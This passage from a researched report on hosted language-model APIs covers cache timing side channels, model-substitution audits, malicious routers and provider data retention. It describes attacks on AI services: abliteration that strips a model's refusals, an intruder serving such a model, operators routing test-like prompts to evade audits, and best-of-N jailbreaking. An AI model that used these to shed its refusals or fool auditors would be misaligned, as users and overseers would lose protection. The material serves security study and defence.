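Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this idea into a test and ran it on 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, so an accidental match with a real customer's text was practically impossible.

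One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt up to 25 times. A second account, playing the attacker, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they also timed completely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

Gu and colleagues compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which calculates the share of each set that falls below every possible cut-off time and uses the largest gap between the two shares. In the example above, 77% of hits and 23% of misses fall below 350 milliseconds, a gap of about 55 percentage points. They set the chance of a false alarm at one in 100 million, but with 250 times in each set, a gap of roughly 28 points was enough to meet that standard.

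"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" tested 17 providers for caching, first within one user's account, then between users in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated customers. Eight had detectable caches, and seven of those shared at least one across customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI also limited its chat model's cache to a single organisation, but shared a cache across customers for a model that turns text into numbers for search.

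The other nine providers may also have had caches. DeepSeek did, and its replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, but the researchers found no difference in timing. They used these counts to confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI closed the shared cache on its search model. The most demanding version of the test cost between $1.69 and $8.44, so almost any customer with two accounts could have run it. But customers had little reason to try, because several providers had never said they kept a cache.

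### Recovering a whole prompt

The audit tested for text the researchers already knew. They also considered recovering unknown text one token at a time, by trying every possible next token and keeping the one that produced a cache hit. They couldn't make this work because one extra cached token saves too little time to measure reliably, and a single wrong guess invalidates every guess after it.

*I Know What You Asked* (Guanlong Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that avoids the timing problem by using the order of responses instead. Some servers can process the request with the longest cache match first. The attacker sends a set of guesses at the next token in the victim's text, surrounded by enough dummy requests to keep the server busy. If one guess is correct, the server processes it before the dummies, and the attacker sees the answers come back in a different order.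 The attacker then keeps that token and starts on the next.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists PromptPeek's reported success rates as 99% for users' inputs, 98% for the templates around them and 95% for whole prompts. The attack took 148 to 306 requests per token. Recovering the clinic's 500-token letter would therefore take 74,000 to 153,000 requests, and the letter would have to stay in the cache throughout.

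These rates hold only if customers share a cache and the server reorders its queue by cache match. Sun and Xiao found that all ten widely used serving programs they checked now take requests in order of arrival by default. Commercial caches can also be coarser. On its recent models, OpenAI reuses a prompt only up to certain points, usually the end of a message, and only if the shared opening has at least 1,024 tokens. An attacker would have to guess an entire message correctly before seeing a cache hit.

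Filling in the blanks of a known text is more practical. Chu and colleagues cite the InputSnatch attack, which guesses one field at a time and succeeded 43% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompts' area of law.

### A separate cache for each customer

The simplest defence is to add a secret value for each customer, called a salt, to the first hash. Every later label depends on the first, so two customers who send identical text get different labels and never hit each other's cache entries. The serving program vLLM accepts a salt with each request.

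Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit of caching is lost when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of it, because different users rarely send long identical openings. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that they remove most of it. Measurements by Chu and colleagues suggest that both can be right. In one collection of multi-turn chats, a user's own earlier messages allowed 31% reuse and other users' messages only 9%. In a collection of varied tasks, reuse was 63%, all of it from other users.

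Giving each user a separate cache increased the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion. The slowdown would probably be much smaller for a company whose staff all use the same app if the provider separated caches by company instead of by person, because the staff would still share one cached copy of the app's instructions.

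### Sharing only text judged harmless

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV to recover some of the lost speed. It keeps each new cache entry private and shares it only after a check finds nothing sensitive in the text. The check runs in the background, so the customer doesn't have to wait for it. SafeKV handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with a separate cache for each user.

The check has three stages. Fixed rules look for recognisable patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers. A small language model reads what the rules let through, and when it is unsure, the large model that the service already runs makes the decision. A sensitive entry becomes shared only if every stage misses it, so Chu and colleagues give the probability of a leak as

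*P* = *α*₁ × *α*₂ × *α*₃

where each *α* is the share of sensitive entries that a stage misses among those that reached it.

Suppose the rules miss 60% of sensitive entries, the small model misses 3% of those, and the large model misses 10% of the rest. Then *P* is 0.6 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.18%, and a service that stores a million sensitive entries a day would share 1,800 of them. The true figure could be higher, because the large model checks only the cases where the small model has low confidence. If the small model has high confidence in all its wrong answers, the third stage catches none of them and the number rises to 18,000.

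A defence of this kind can't be more reliable than the program that judges the text, and such programs do worse on unfamiliar material. One detector had a reported accuracy of 99.4%, but when Chu and colleagues tested it on 16 kinds of personal data that were new to it, it found only 33.4% of the data. The small model they chose instead was right about 97% of the time on ordinary prompts but only about half the time on long prompts where the meaning depended on context. SafeKV also watches for suspicious patterns of reuse and can make a cache entry private again, but this comes too late if the attacker needs only one attempt.

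Even a perfect check for sensitive text would miss some leaks, because harmless text can reveal something private about the person who sent it. A public leaflet about HIV treatment isn't sensitive, but the fact that a clinic's app just looked it up for a patient may be. Sun and Xiao tested this with an app that answers questions by retrieving passages from Wikipedia. They assumed that the attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to pick the retrieved passage from four candidates. The attacker picked the right one 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server running at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

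### Hiding the hits

Another defence is to keep the shared cache but delay the answer after a hit, so that the hit looks like a miss. Customers lose the speed, but the provider still saves computing time. Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that this doesn't hide the hit, because the saved computing time speeds up other requests.

A server processes its queue in steps, each with a limited number of tokens. When the cache lets a request skip 1,024 tokens of work, the requests behind it are processed sooner. The attacker sends a guess followed by 16 short requests. In the experiment, all 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier when the guess was in the cache. Delaying the answer to the guess doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker times the other 16 requests.

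On a busier server, the attacker places short requests before and after the guess and counts how many steps they take. With recorded traffic running at up to half the server's capacity, one guess was enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The attacker was at least 98 percentage points more likely to answer "cached" when the text was there than when it wasn't. Sun and Xiao ran these tests on their own servers, not on a commercial service. The attack confirms guesses but doesn't recover unknown text, and a long list of guesses produces false alarms. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, a positive answer could be right as little as 14% of the time.

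Random delays would have to be very long to be an effective defense. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but Sun and Xiao's attacker kept an advantage above 0.98 against them under load. Cutting the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, so customers would lose more time than the cache saves them.

Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to any method of hiding hits. If an attacker's advantage is at most *ε*, and *k* other accounts have sent a text, then a customer's average benefit from those accounts' cache entries is at most *R* × *k* × *ε*, where *R* is the range of possible waiting times. With waits of up to one second, ten other accounts and an advantage of 0.001, the benefit is at most 10 milliseconds, and with an advantage of zero there is no benefit. Lampson reached a similar conclusion about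 covert channels in 1973. A provider can still keep the saving for itself by leaving the accelerator idle for the time a hit saves, but then customers gain nothing from each other's entries.

### Software that mixes up customers' data

Separate caches don't help if the serving software has a bug or an attacker has taken control of it. In 2023 a caching bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to produce a more direct leak. They altered the function that finds each request's cache entries so that it always returned the first request's entries. A user who wrote "Hello, I am Bob" received a reply addressed to Alice.

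The GIFT defence puts a small trusted program between the serving software and the GPU. Each user has an encryption key, and the serving software handles only encrypted data, which is enough for it to schedule requests and move data. The trusted program decrypts the data just before it enters the GPU. It then records which user owns each region of GPU memory and follows the data through the calculation, using rules the researchers worked out in advance for each GPU program. It blocks any operation that would combine two users' data and encrypts each result with its owner's key.

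GIFT reduced the number of requests a busy server could handle by at most 5%. A version that also uses confidential computing reduced it by up to 10.7%. GIFT would have stopped the reply to Bob, but Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, so it does not protect against an attacker who measures response times. A provider that wants both kinds of protection also needs separate caches.

### Reading the packets

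An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, can learn about a conversation without sharing a server with the victim. Some AI providers began padding their packets after Weiss and colleagues' 2024 experiment with packet lengths. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or published Whisper Leak, an attack that uses packet sizes and timing to identify a conversation's topic.

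Researchers trained programs to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering among thousands of unrelated questions, and tested 28 language models. For many of the models, the programs separated the two groups almost perfectly. The researchers also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations for many models, with no false alarms. A government could use this to identify some of the people asking about a forbidden subject.

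OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI introduced protections. Padding disguises packet sizes but not their timing. Providers can also send several tokens together or insert dummy packets, but McDonald and Bar Or found that each of these measures only weakened the attack. A customer who doesn't need to see the answer appear word by word can switch streaming off, which removes most of the pattern.

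### Who shares a cache in late 2026

The main providers no longer let unrelated customers share a cache, according to their own documentation and to Sun and Xiao, who reviewed several of them in October 2026. The providers draw the boundary in different places. OpenAI's guide states its boundary explicitly. For Claude models, Google Cloud describes the boundary on its own platform, and Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a page from an outside training course, describes the one on Anthropic's platform.

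| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation, within one processing region |
| Claude models from Anthropic | Users in one workspace, a subdivision of a company's account |
| Claude models on Google Cloud | Users of one Google Cloud project |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Users of one Azure subscription |

Users inside these boundaries can still test guesses about each other's prompts, and they may not need to measure response times to do so. OpenAI's replies include the number of tokens that came from the cache, so that customers can check the discount on their bills. If an app passes this number on to its users, one of them can submit a guessed prompt and see how much of it was already cached. OpenAI recommends that developers guard against such probing by giving each of their own customers a separate cache key, but the key is optional.

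Gateways can cause unrelated customers to share a cache. OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests to a provider under its own account, so the provider treats all of those customers as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (2026) reports that different OpenRouter customers shared a cache at all three of the large providers tested. The caches stayed separate when customers went directly to the provider or used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter.

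*KeyPooling* (2026) describes the same loss of identity at other intermediaries and notes that coding agents make it easier to exploit. An agent's long public instructions come before the private request, so an attacker already knows enough of the text to reach the minimum length for caching.

A gateway could fix this by sending a separate cache key for each customer to any provider that accepts one. Its customers would then lose the discount on prompt openings they have in common, such as the instructions of a popular coding agent.

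## Model substitution: the Prime Intellect incident and the tests for it

Gateway customers can't see whose account their prompts are sent under or which model answers them. This mattered in November 2026 at Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power and hosts open models.

At 01:24 UTC on 8 November, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced one of the company's running copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open Chinese model. For the next 53 hours, requests sent to that copy were answered by an "abliterated" version, altered so that it rarely refuses harmful requests. People usually make such versions by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and removing it from the weights, which leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. The altered weights were already public, so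 the intruder didn't have to make them.

Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights on three sets of harmful prompts:

| Test set | Prompts | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

Capability scores did not change on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests customer-service tasks. The intruder also did not change the tokenizer or the server's settings. Anyone monitoring benchmark scores would have seen no sign of a problem, because ordinary quality checks test for wrong answers and contain few requests that a model should refuse.

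Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review its answers from those days. The company doesn't log requests, so it couldn't review the answers for them. If the clinic had used this model in a chatbot for patients and kept no records, nobody could find out whether the chatbot had told someone how to take an overdose. The company found no sign that the intruder had recorded prompts or answers. Its notice doesn't explain how the intruder got in or how staff noticed.

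### Defining service integrity

Zhou and colleagues give a formal definition of service integrity, the promise that the intruder broke. In slightly simplified notation, a service keeps the promise if, for every prompt *x* in a workload *X*,

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*₀(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *c*(*x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X* | The prompts for which the promise must hold |
| *M*₀(*x*) | Every output the contracted model could give to *x*, with its probability |
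| *S*(*x*) | The same for whatever the service actually runs |
| *D* | An agreed measure of the distance between the two |
| *ε* | The largest distance allowed |
| *τ*(*x*) | The number of tokens the service really used |
| *π* | The published pricing rule |
| *c*(*x*) | The amount billed |

The outputs include hidden reasoning, which often has more than ten times as many tokens as the visible answer. A provider that pads the reasoning breaks the first condition, and one that misreports the number of tokens breaks the second. A customer who looks at answers one at a time can't detect either.

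Suppose *D* is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any outcome. The original refused 98% of the JailbreakBench prompts and the altered version 1%, so the average distance on those prompts is at least 0.97. If 5% of requests go to the altered version, the distance drops to about 0.05, which could be within the tolerance *ε*. The choice of *X* matters just as much, because a contract that covered only science questions might not have revealed the problem at Prime Intellect.

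### Why some tolerance is needed

The same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, and honest providers also make mistakes. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

One fault sent short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. The share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service or 0.0004% on Google Cloud. A customer who tested Claude through Google could therefore have found no problem while direct customers were getting bad answers.

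A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips caused the second fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in the compiler that prepares code for those chips. The server chose the next token using a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable ones, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the cause.

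Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the causes. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on live systems.

Open models vary more because anyone can host them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares the Kimi K2 model on its maker's own service with the same model on vLLM, a widely used serving program. The maker's service produced 1,286 successful tool calls with no formatting errors, but the first attempt on vLLM did far worse.

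The model's maker, Moonshot AI, has since published a test suite for hosting companies. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users couldn't tell a weak model from a badly installed one. The suite's six parts check settings, image reading, long calculations, tool calls and programming, and together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The suite should catch many careless installations and heavily compressed copies, but no part measures refusals, so a version like the one at Prime Intellect could pass.

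### Testing for missing refusals

A customer can test for missing refusals by sending prompts that the genuine model almost always refuses. If every request went to the altered version, two prompts would give near-conclusive evidence, because a genuine model that refuses such prompts 98% of the time would answer both only once in 2,500 tries.

Partial substitution takes more work. Suppose 5% of traffic goes to a version that refuses 1% of harmful prompts. The share of prompts that get an answer rises from 2% to

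0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0685, or about 6.9%.

The customer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard approximate formula for the number of prompts is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

With *p*₀ = 0.02 and *p*₁ = 0.0685, the formula gives about 83 prompts. This is a slight underestimate because the events are so rare. An exact calculation gives 97 prompts, with an alarm if the model answers five or more. A customer who ran this test daily would get about 17 false alarms a year, so it makes sense to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

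The number of prompts needed depends heavily on which ones the customer uses. The genuine DeepSeek model refused only 82.5% of the HarmBench prompts, and with that set the customer would need about 555 prompts to detect the same substitution. The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent 5% chance of reaching the altered version. Some services keep sending a customer to the same server, as Anthropic's did, so one customer in 20 might reach the altered version every time and the other 19 never. Testing from several accounts would help.

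### Comparing whole answers

A cheaper model may refuse just as reliably as the one the customer ordered, so a test for ordinary substitution has to use answers other than refusals. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit from mid-2024 in which Gao and colleagues compared answers from nine commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models with answers from the published weights. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the audit method's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4% across a range of simulated changes.

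Newer tests need fewer tokens. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number or a colour, each model has its favourites. The auditor puts five such questions to the suspect service, 50 times each on average, and compares the answers with a stored set from a trusted source. Each question yields a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both services were the same. The Cauchy combination test merges them by averaging

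tan((0.5 − *p*) × π)

over the questions and converting the result back into a single *p*-value. If four questions show nothing (*p* = 0.5) and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is 0.005, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.4 and hide the one informative question. In trials with 16 models and 240 possible swaps, the test usually detected a complete substitution. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit came to between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

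The test can also flag a genuine model, because a hidden instruction or a changed setting may shift the favourites. *AgentProv* (2026) makes the same criticism of text-based tests in general, since a provider's added instructions can make an honest service look fraudulent. It instead compares which tools a model calls, and it told apart all 630 pairs of models in its trials. Compression makes it harder to decide what counts as the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that two hosts of one Qwen model, which declared different numerical precision, were perfectly distinguishable from their text, although other differences between the hosts could have caused this.

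 For a DeepSeek model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that the same comparison did only somewhat better than guessing.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for honest variation. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be to it:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

The sums run over the answer's tokens. For each token, *s* is −log of the probability that the claimed model gave it, *H* is the expected value of *s* at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of *s*. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift the scores of all answers together, so the auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), until the scores centre on zero. With a substitute model, some answers still stand out after this adjustment, so the auditor counts those with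 *z* above 3. For long answers from one Qwen model, finding more than five of these in 200 raised an alarm.

The test gave false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests detected nothing at that substitution rate once Mei and colleagues had adjusted them to tolerate the same variation in honest endpoints. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the new test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute handled a quarter of the requests. An abliterated version is probably at least as close to its original on everyday prompts, so it may also be hard to detect. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so the test can't be used on closed models such as Claude.

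### What audits of resellers found

Some of the worst results come from "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models in countries where the makers don't offer it, without documenting their source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals with no clear public identity, and four have since closed.

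The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Eleven failed an identity check based on the model's style of answering, and another three differed considerably from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% of the questions right on MedQA, a medical exam, through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On safety tests, some endpoints scored lower for harmfulness than the official model and others scored nearly twice as high. A paper that measured a model's safety through such a service could therefore overstate or understate it. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check doesn't prove which model answered or that the seller intended to deceive.

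A reseller can also use the right model but change its answer. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), the survey of 428 routers mentioned earlier, covered 28 bought on sites such as Taobao and 400 free ones from public communities. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router and executed every returned command in an isolated environment to see what it did. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Only free routers stole credentials. Seventeen used AWS keys that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

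Two of the nine routers hid their attacks. Crosley (2026) explains in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that one attacked only after its first 50 requests, while the other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking permission, and only on Rust or Go projects. The researchers may have missed routers with other triggers, and their sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities.

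Liu and colleagues also set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other operators started sending customers' traffic through them. About two billion tokens passed through, exposing 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking the user. The customers had chosen only the first company on the route, as with the hidden forwarding that Dragos found.

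### Tests that an operator can recognise

The router that waited for 50 requests would pass any test of fewer than 50 requests. An operator who reads prompts can evade tests more effectively by sending anything that looks like a test to the genuine model. Such tests can be recognised because the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are public and ordinary customers rarely ask for a random colour 50 times.

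A seller of cheap substitutes can defeat refusal tests especially easily. Harmful requests are a small part of normal traffic, so the seller could send all of them to the genuine model and still save money on everything else. An intruder who wants the service to answer harmful requests can't send them all to the genuine model, because it would refuse them. But the intruder could still recognise the exact wording of public test sets and send only those prompts to the genuine model. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by rewording the prompts, keeping them private and spreading them through normal traffic. The method of Mei and colleagues has an advantage here because it works on ordinary prompts.

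### Attested gateways

Customers wouldn't need to catch a dishonest gateway if its operator had no way of interfering. The attested gateway of Xie and colleagues passes answers on unchanged from inside a TEE. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, add a contract for each request. The customer lists the providers and models that may answer first, the ones that may take over, the failures that permit a switch, the maximum number of attempts and the prices. If the clinic allows provider B only after a timeout at provider A, the software in the TEE won't send a request straight to B. At the end it signs a record of the route, a fingerprint of the complete answer and the expected charge:

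charge = [*λ*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *n*꜀) + *λ*꜀*n*꜀ + *λ*ₒ*n*ₒ] / 1,000,000

Here *n*ᵢ, *n*꜀ and *n*ₒ are the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens, and each *λ* is the matching price per million tokens. At prices of $1, $0.10 and $4, a request with 4,500 input tokens, 4,000 of them cached, and 200 output tokens should cost 0.17 cents.

The gateway added less than half a millisecond of delay for 95% of requests in a software test, and a prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests. But the gateway takes the token counts from the provider. If the provider reports 400 output tokens instead of 200, the gateway signs a charge of 0.25 cents. It also can't check which model the provider ran, so during the Prime Intellect incident it would have issued valid records for answers from the altered version.

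A signature from the provider would have the same limit, because Prime Intellect's own server would probably have signed the altered model's answers. Liu and colleagues want providers to sign their answers so that no router can alter them unnoticed, and Crosley reports that they found no major provider doing so. Signatures would expose malicious code like the nine routers inserted, but they wouldn't prevent credential theft, which was more common in the study.

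### Proof that a filter ran

Customers who care mainly about safety could ask for evidence about a guardrail, a separate filter that checks requests and answers. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a developer runs an agent inside a TEE together with an open-source guardrail. The hardware measures the guardrail and the program around it, but the agent stays private. For each answer, the TEE signs a document containing that measurement and a hash of the request and answer, so a user can check that the answer went through the named guardrail.

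In trials on Amazon's cloud, the TEE made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary one that could run the agent. The checks caught every simulated attempt to change the filter's code, the signed document or the answer.

A filter can work badly even when there is proof that it ran. The safety filter in the trials, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source filter and write an agent that gets harmful answers past it. Jin, Duan and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their method as proof of safety. For the clinic's chatbot, such a filter might have blocked about half of the altered model's harmful answers, and the proof that it ran would have looked the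 same for the answers it let through.

### Checking the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that keeps the weights secret, would also have exposed the intruder's version, because customers could have computed the expected commitment from DeepSeek's published files. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take 50 hours, nearly as long as the Prime Intellect incident. FlashProve and Sable are far faster, but still too slow for everyday use.

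AFTUNE, the system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues propose, checks only samples of the computation. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks and stores the intermediate values that pass from one block to the next. It sends the customer hashes of these values, so that it can't change them later. The customer then picks a block, and a TEE at the provider recomputes it and compares the results with the stored values, allowing for rounding. The TEE has to hold only one block at a time, and the model can run at nearly full speed on ordinary accelerators.

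The provider doesn't know in advance which blocks the customer will pick. If 5% of requests went to a version with changes in every block, checking one block in each of 60 randomly chosen requests would give a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. The provider has to cooperate and keep the intermediate values until the customer has had time to choose. Those values can be enough to reconstruct a prompt, so a provider that has promised zero data retention might not be allowed to store them.

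## Deleting prompts or monitoring for misuse: retention at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

A provider that deletes every prompt also deletes the evidence of how customers used the model. It can first run a classifier, a program that labels text as harmful or harmless, on each request. But some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 1% chance of working, 300 versions have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A classifier that judges each version separately may miss the one that works, but anyone who saw all 300 together would recognise the attack.

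To look for misuse across several prompts, a provider has to keep them for a while. Anything it keeps can leak, as Together AI's stored test samples did, and a court can demand it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft handle this conflict between monitoring and deletion differently, and their rules contain exceptions that a customer could easily overlook.

### What OpenAI keeps

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its API (the interface developers use) unless the customer opts in. It still keeps logs to monitor for abuse, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some features also need to store data to work. The Responses API, one of the main ways of calling a model, keeps each response for at least 30 days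 unless the developer turns storage off.

Customers can apply for one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the abuse logs. ZDR does the same and also forces the storage setting off. Features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files and batch jobs, still store data if the customer uses them. Encrypted cached keys and values may also stay on a GPU machine for up to 24 hours. OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

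After giving written notice, OpenAI can withdraw either exemption from a particular customer for particular models and apply one of two substitutes. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff may review only if the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff can read whatever its classifiers flag.

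### What Anthropic keeps

For most Claude models, Anthropic deletes API customers' prompts and answers within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's developer guide, *API and data retention*, instead states that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content from these models by default, but it is safer for customers to assume that Anthropic keeps it for up to 30 days.

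Even with ZDR, Anthropic may keep flagged text for two years. It also keeps safety classifier results for ZDR customers. And the API still lets ZDR customers use features that store data. If the clinic's developer sent a day's letters as one overnight batch, Anthropic would keep them for 29 days despite ZDR. Anthropic's separate arrangement for American health data is safer in this respect, because the API rejects such requests with an error.

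Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has made an exception for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Their prompts and answers are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's and Google's clouds, where the data stays with the cloud company. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models by November, each a version of Claude Mythos or Claude Fable. An organisation with ZDR must switch on retention for a workspace before using these models there.

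By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Consumers have fewer choices. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to erase a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, but it may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training. OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on its consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

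### What Microsoft keeps

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure cloud and doesn't pass customers' prompts to OpenAI. Microsoft's software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Usually another AI model reviews the sample and stores nothing. If human review is needed, Microsoft puts the sample in a separate store. Authorised employees fetch individual requests by ID, from secured workstations and with a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also based there. Microsoft's guide gives no time limit for keeping the stored samples.

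Customers can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which ends the storage and the human review but not the automated review. If the automated review then finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, so a small clinic might not qualify. Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria.

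An approved customer can look up a value called "ContentLogging" in its Azure account, which is "false" when storage is off. This can reveal an administrative mistake, but the customer still has to trust the value Microsoft displays, because there is no attestation to verify it.

| Arrangement | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed to prevent harm |
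| OpenAI API with ZDR | Not kept | Not kept, except images of possible child abuse |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API with ZDR | Not kept | Up to 2 years |
| Claude's Covered Models | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Azure, default | Not kept for monitoring | Samples kept for human review, with no stated limit |
| Azure, modified monitoring | Not kept for monitoring | Not kept for monitoring |

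### The New York Times order

A court can extend any of these periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their chats, and the evidence with them. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

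OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after its user deleted it. Under the order, it moved deleted chats to separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open. The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to API customers without ZDR. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, whose customers set their own retention periods, or to the version for universities. API customers with ZDR were unaffected because, as OpenAI said at the time, it had never kept their data, and the order didn't require it to start recording their requests.

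OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, as well as data from accounts the publishers had identified.

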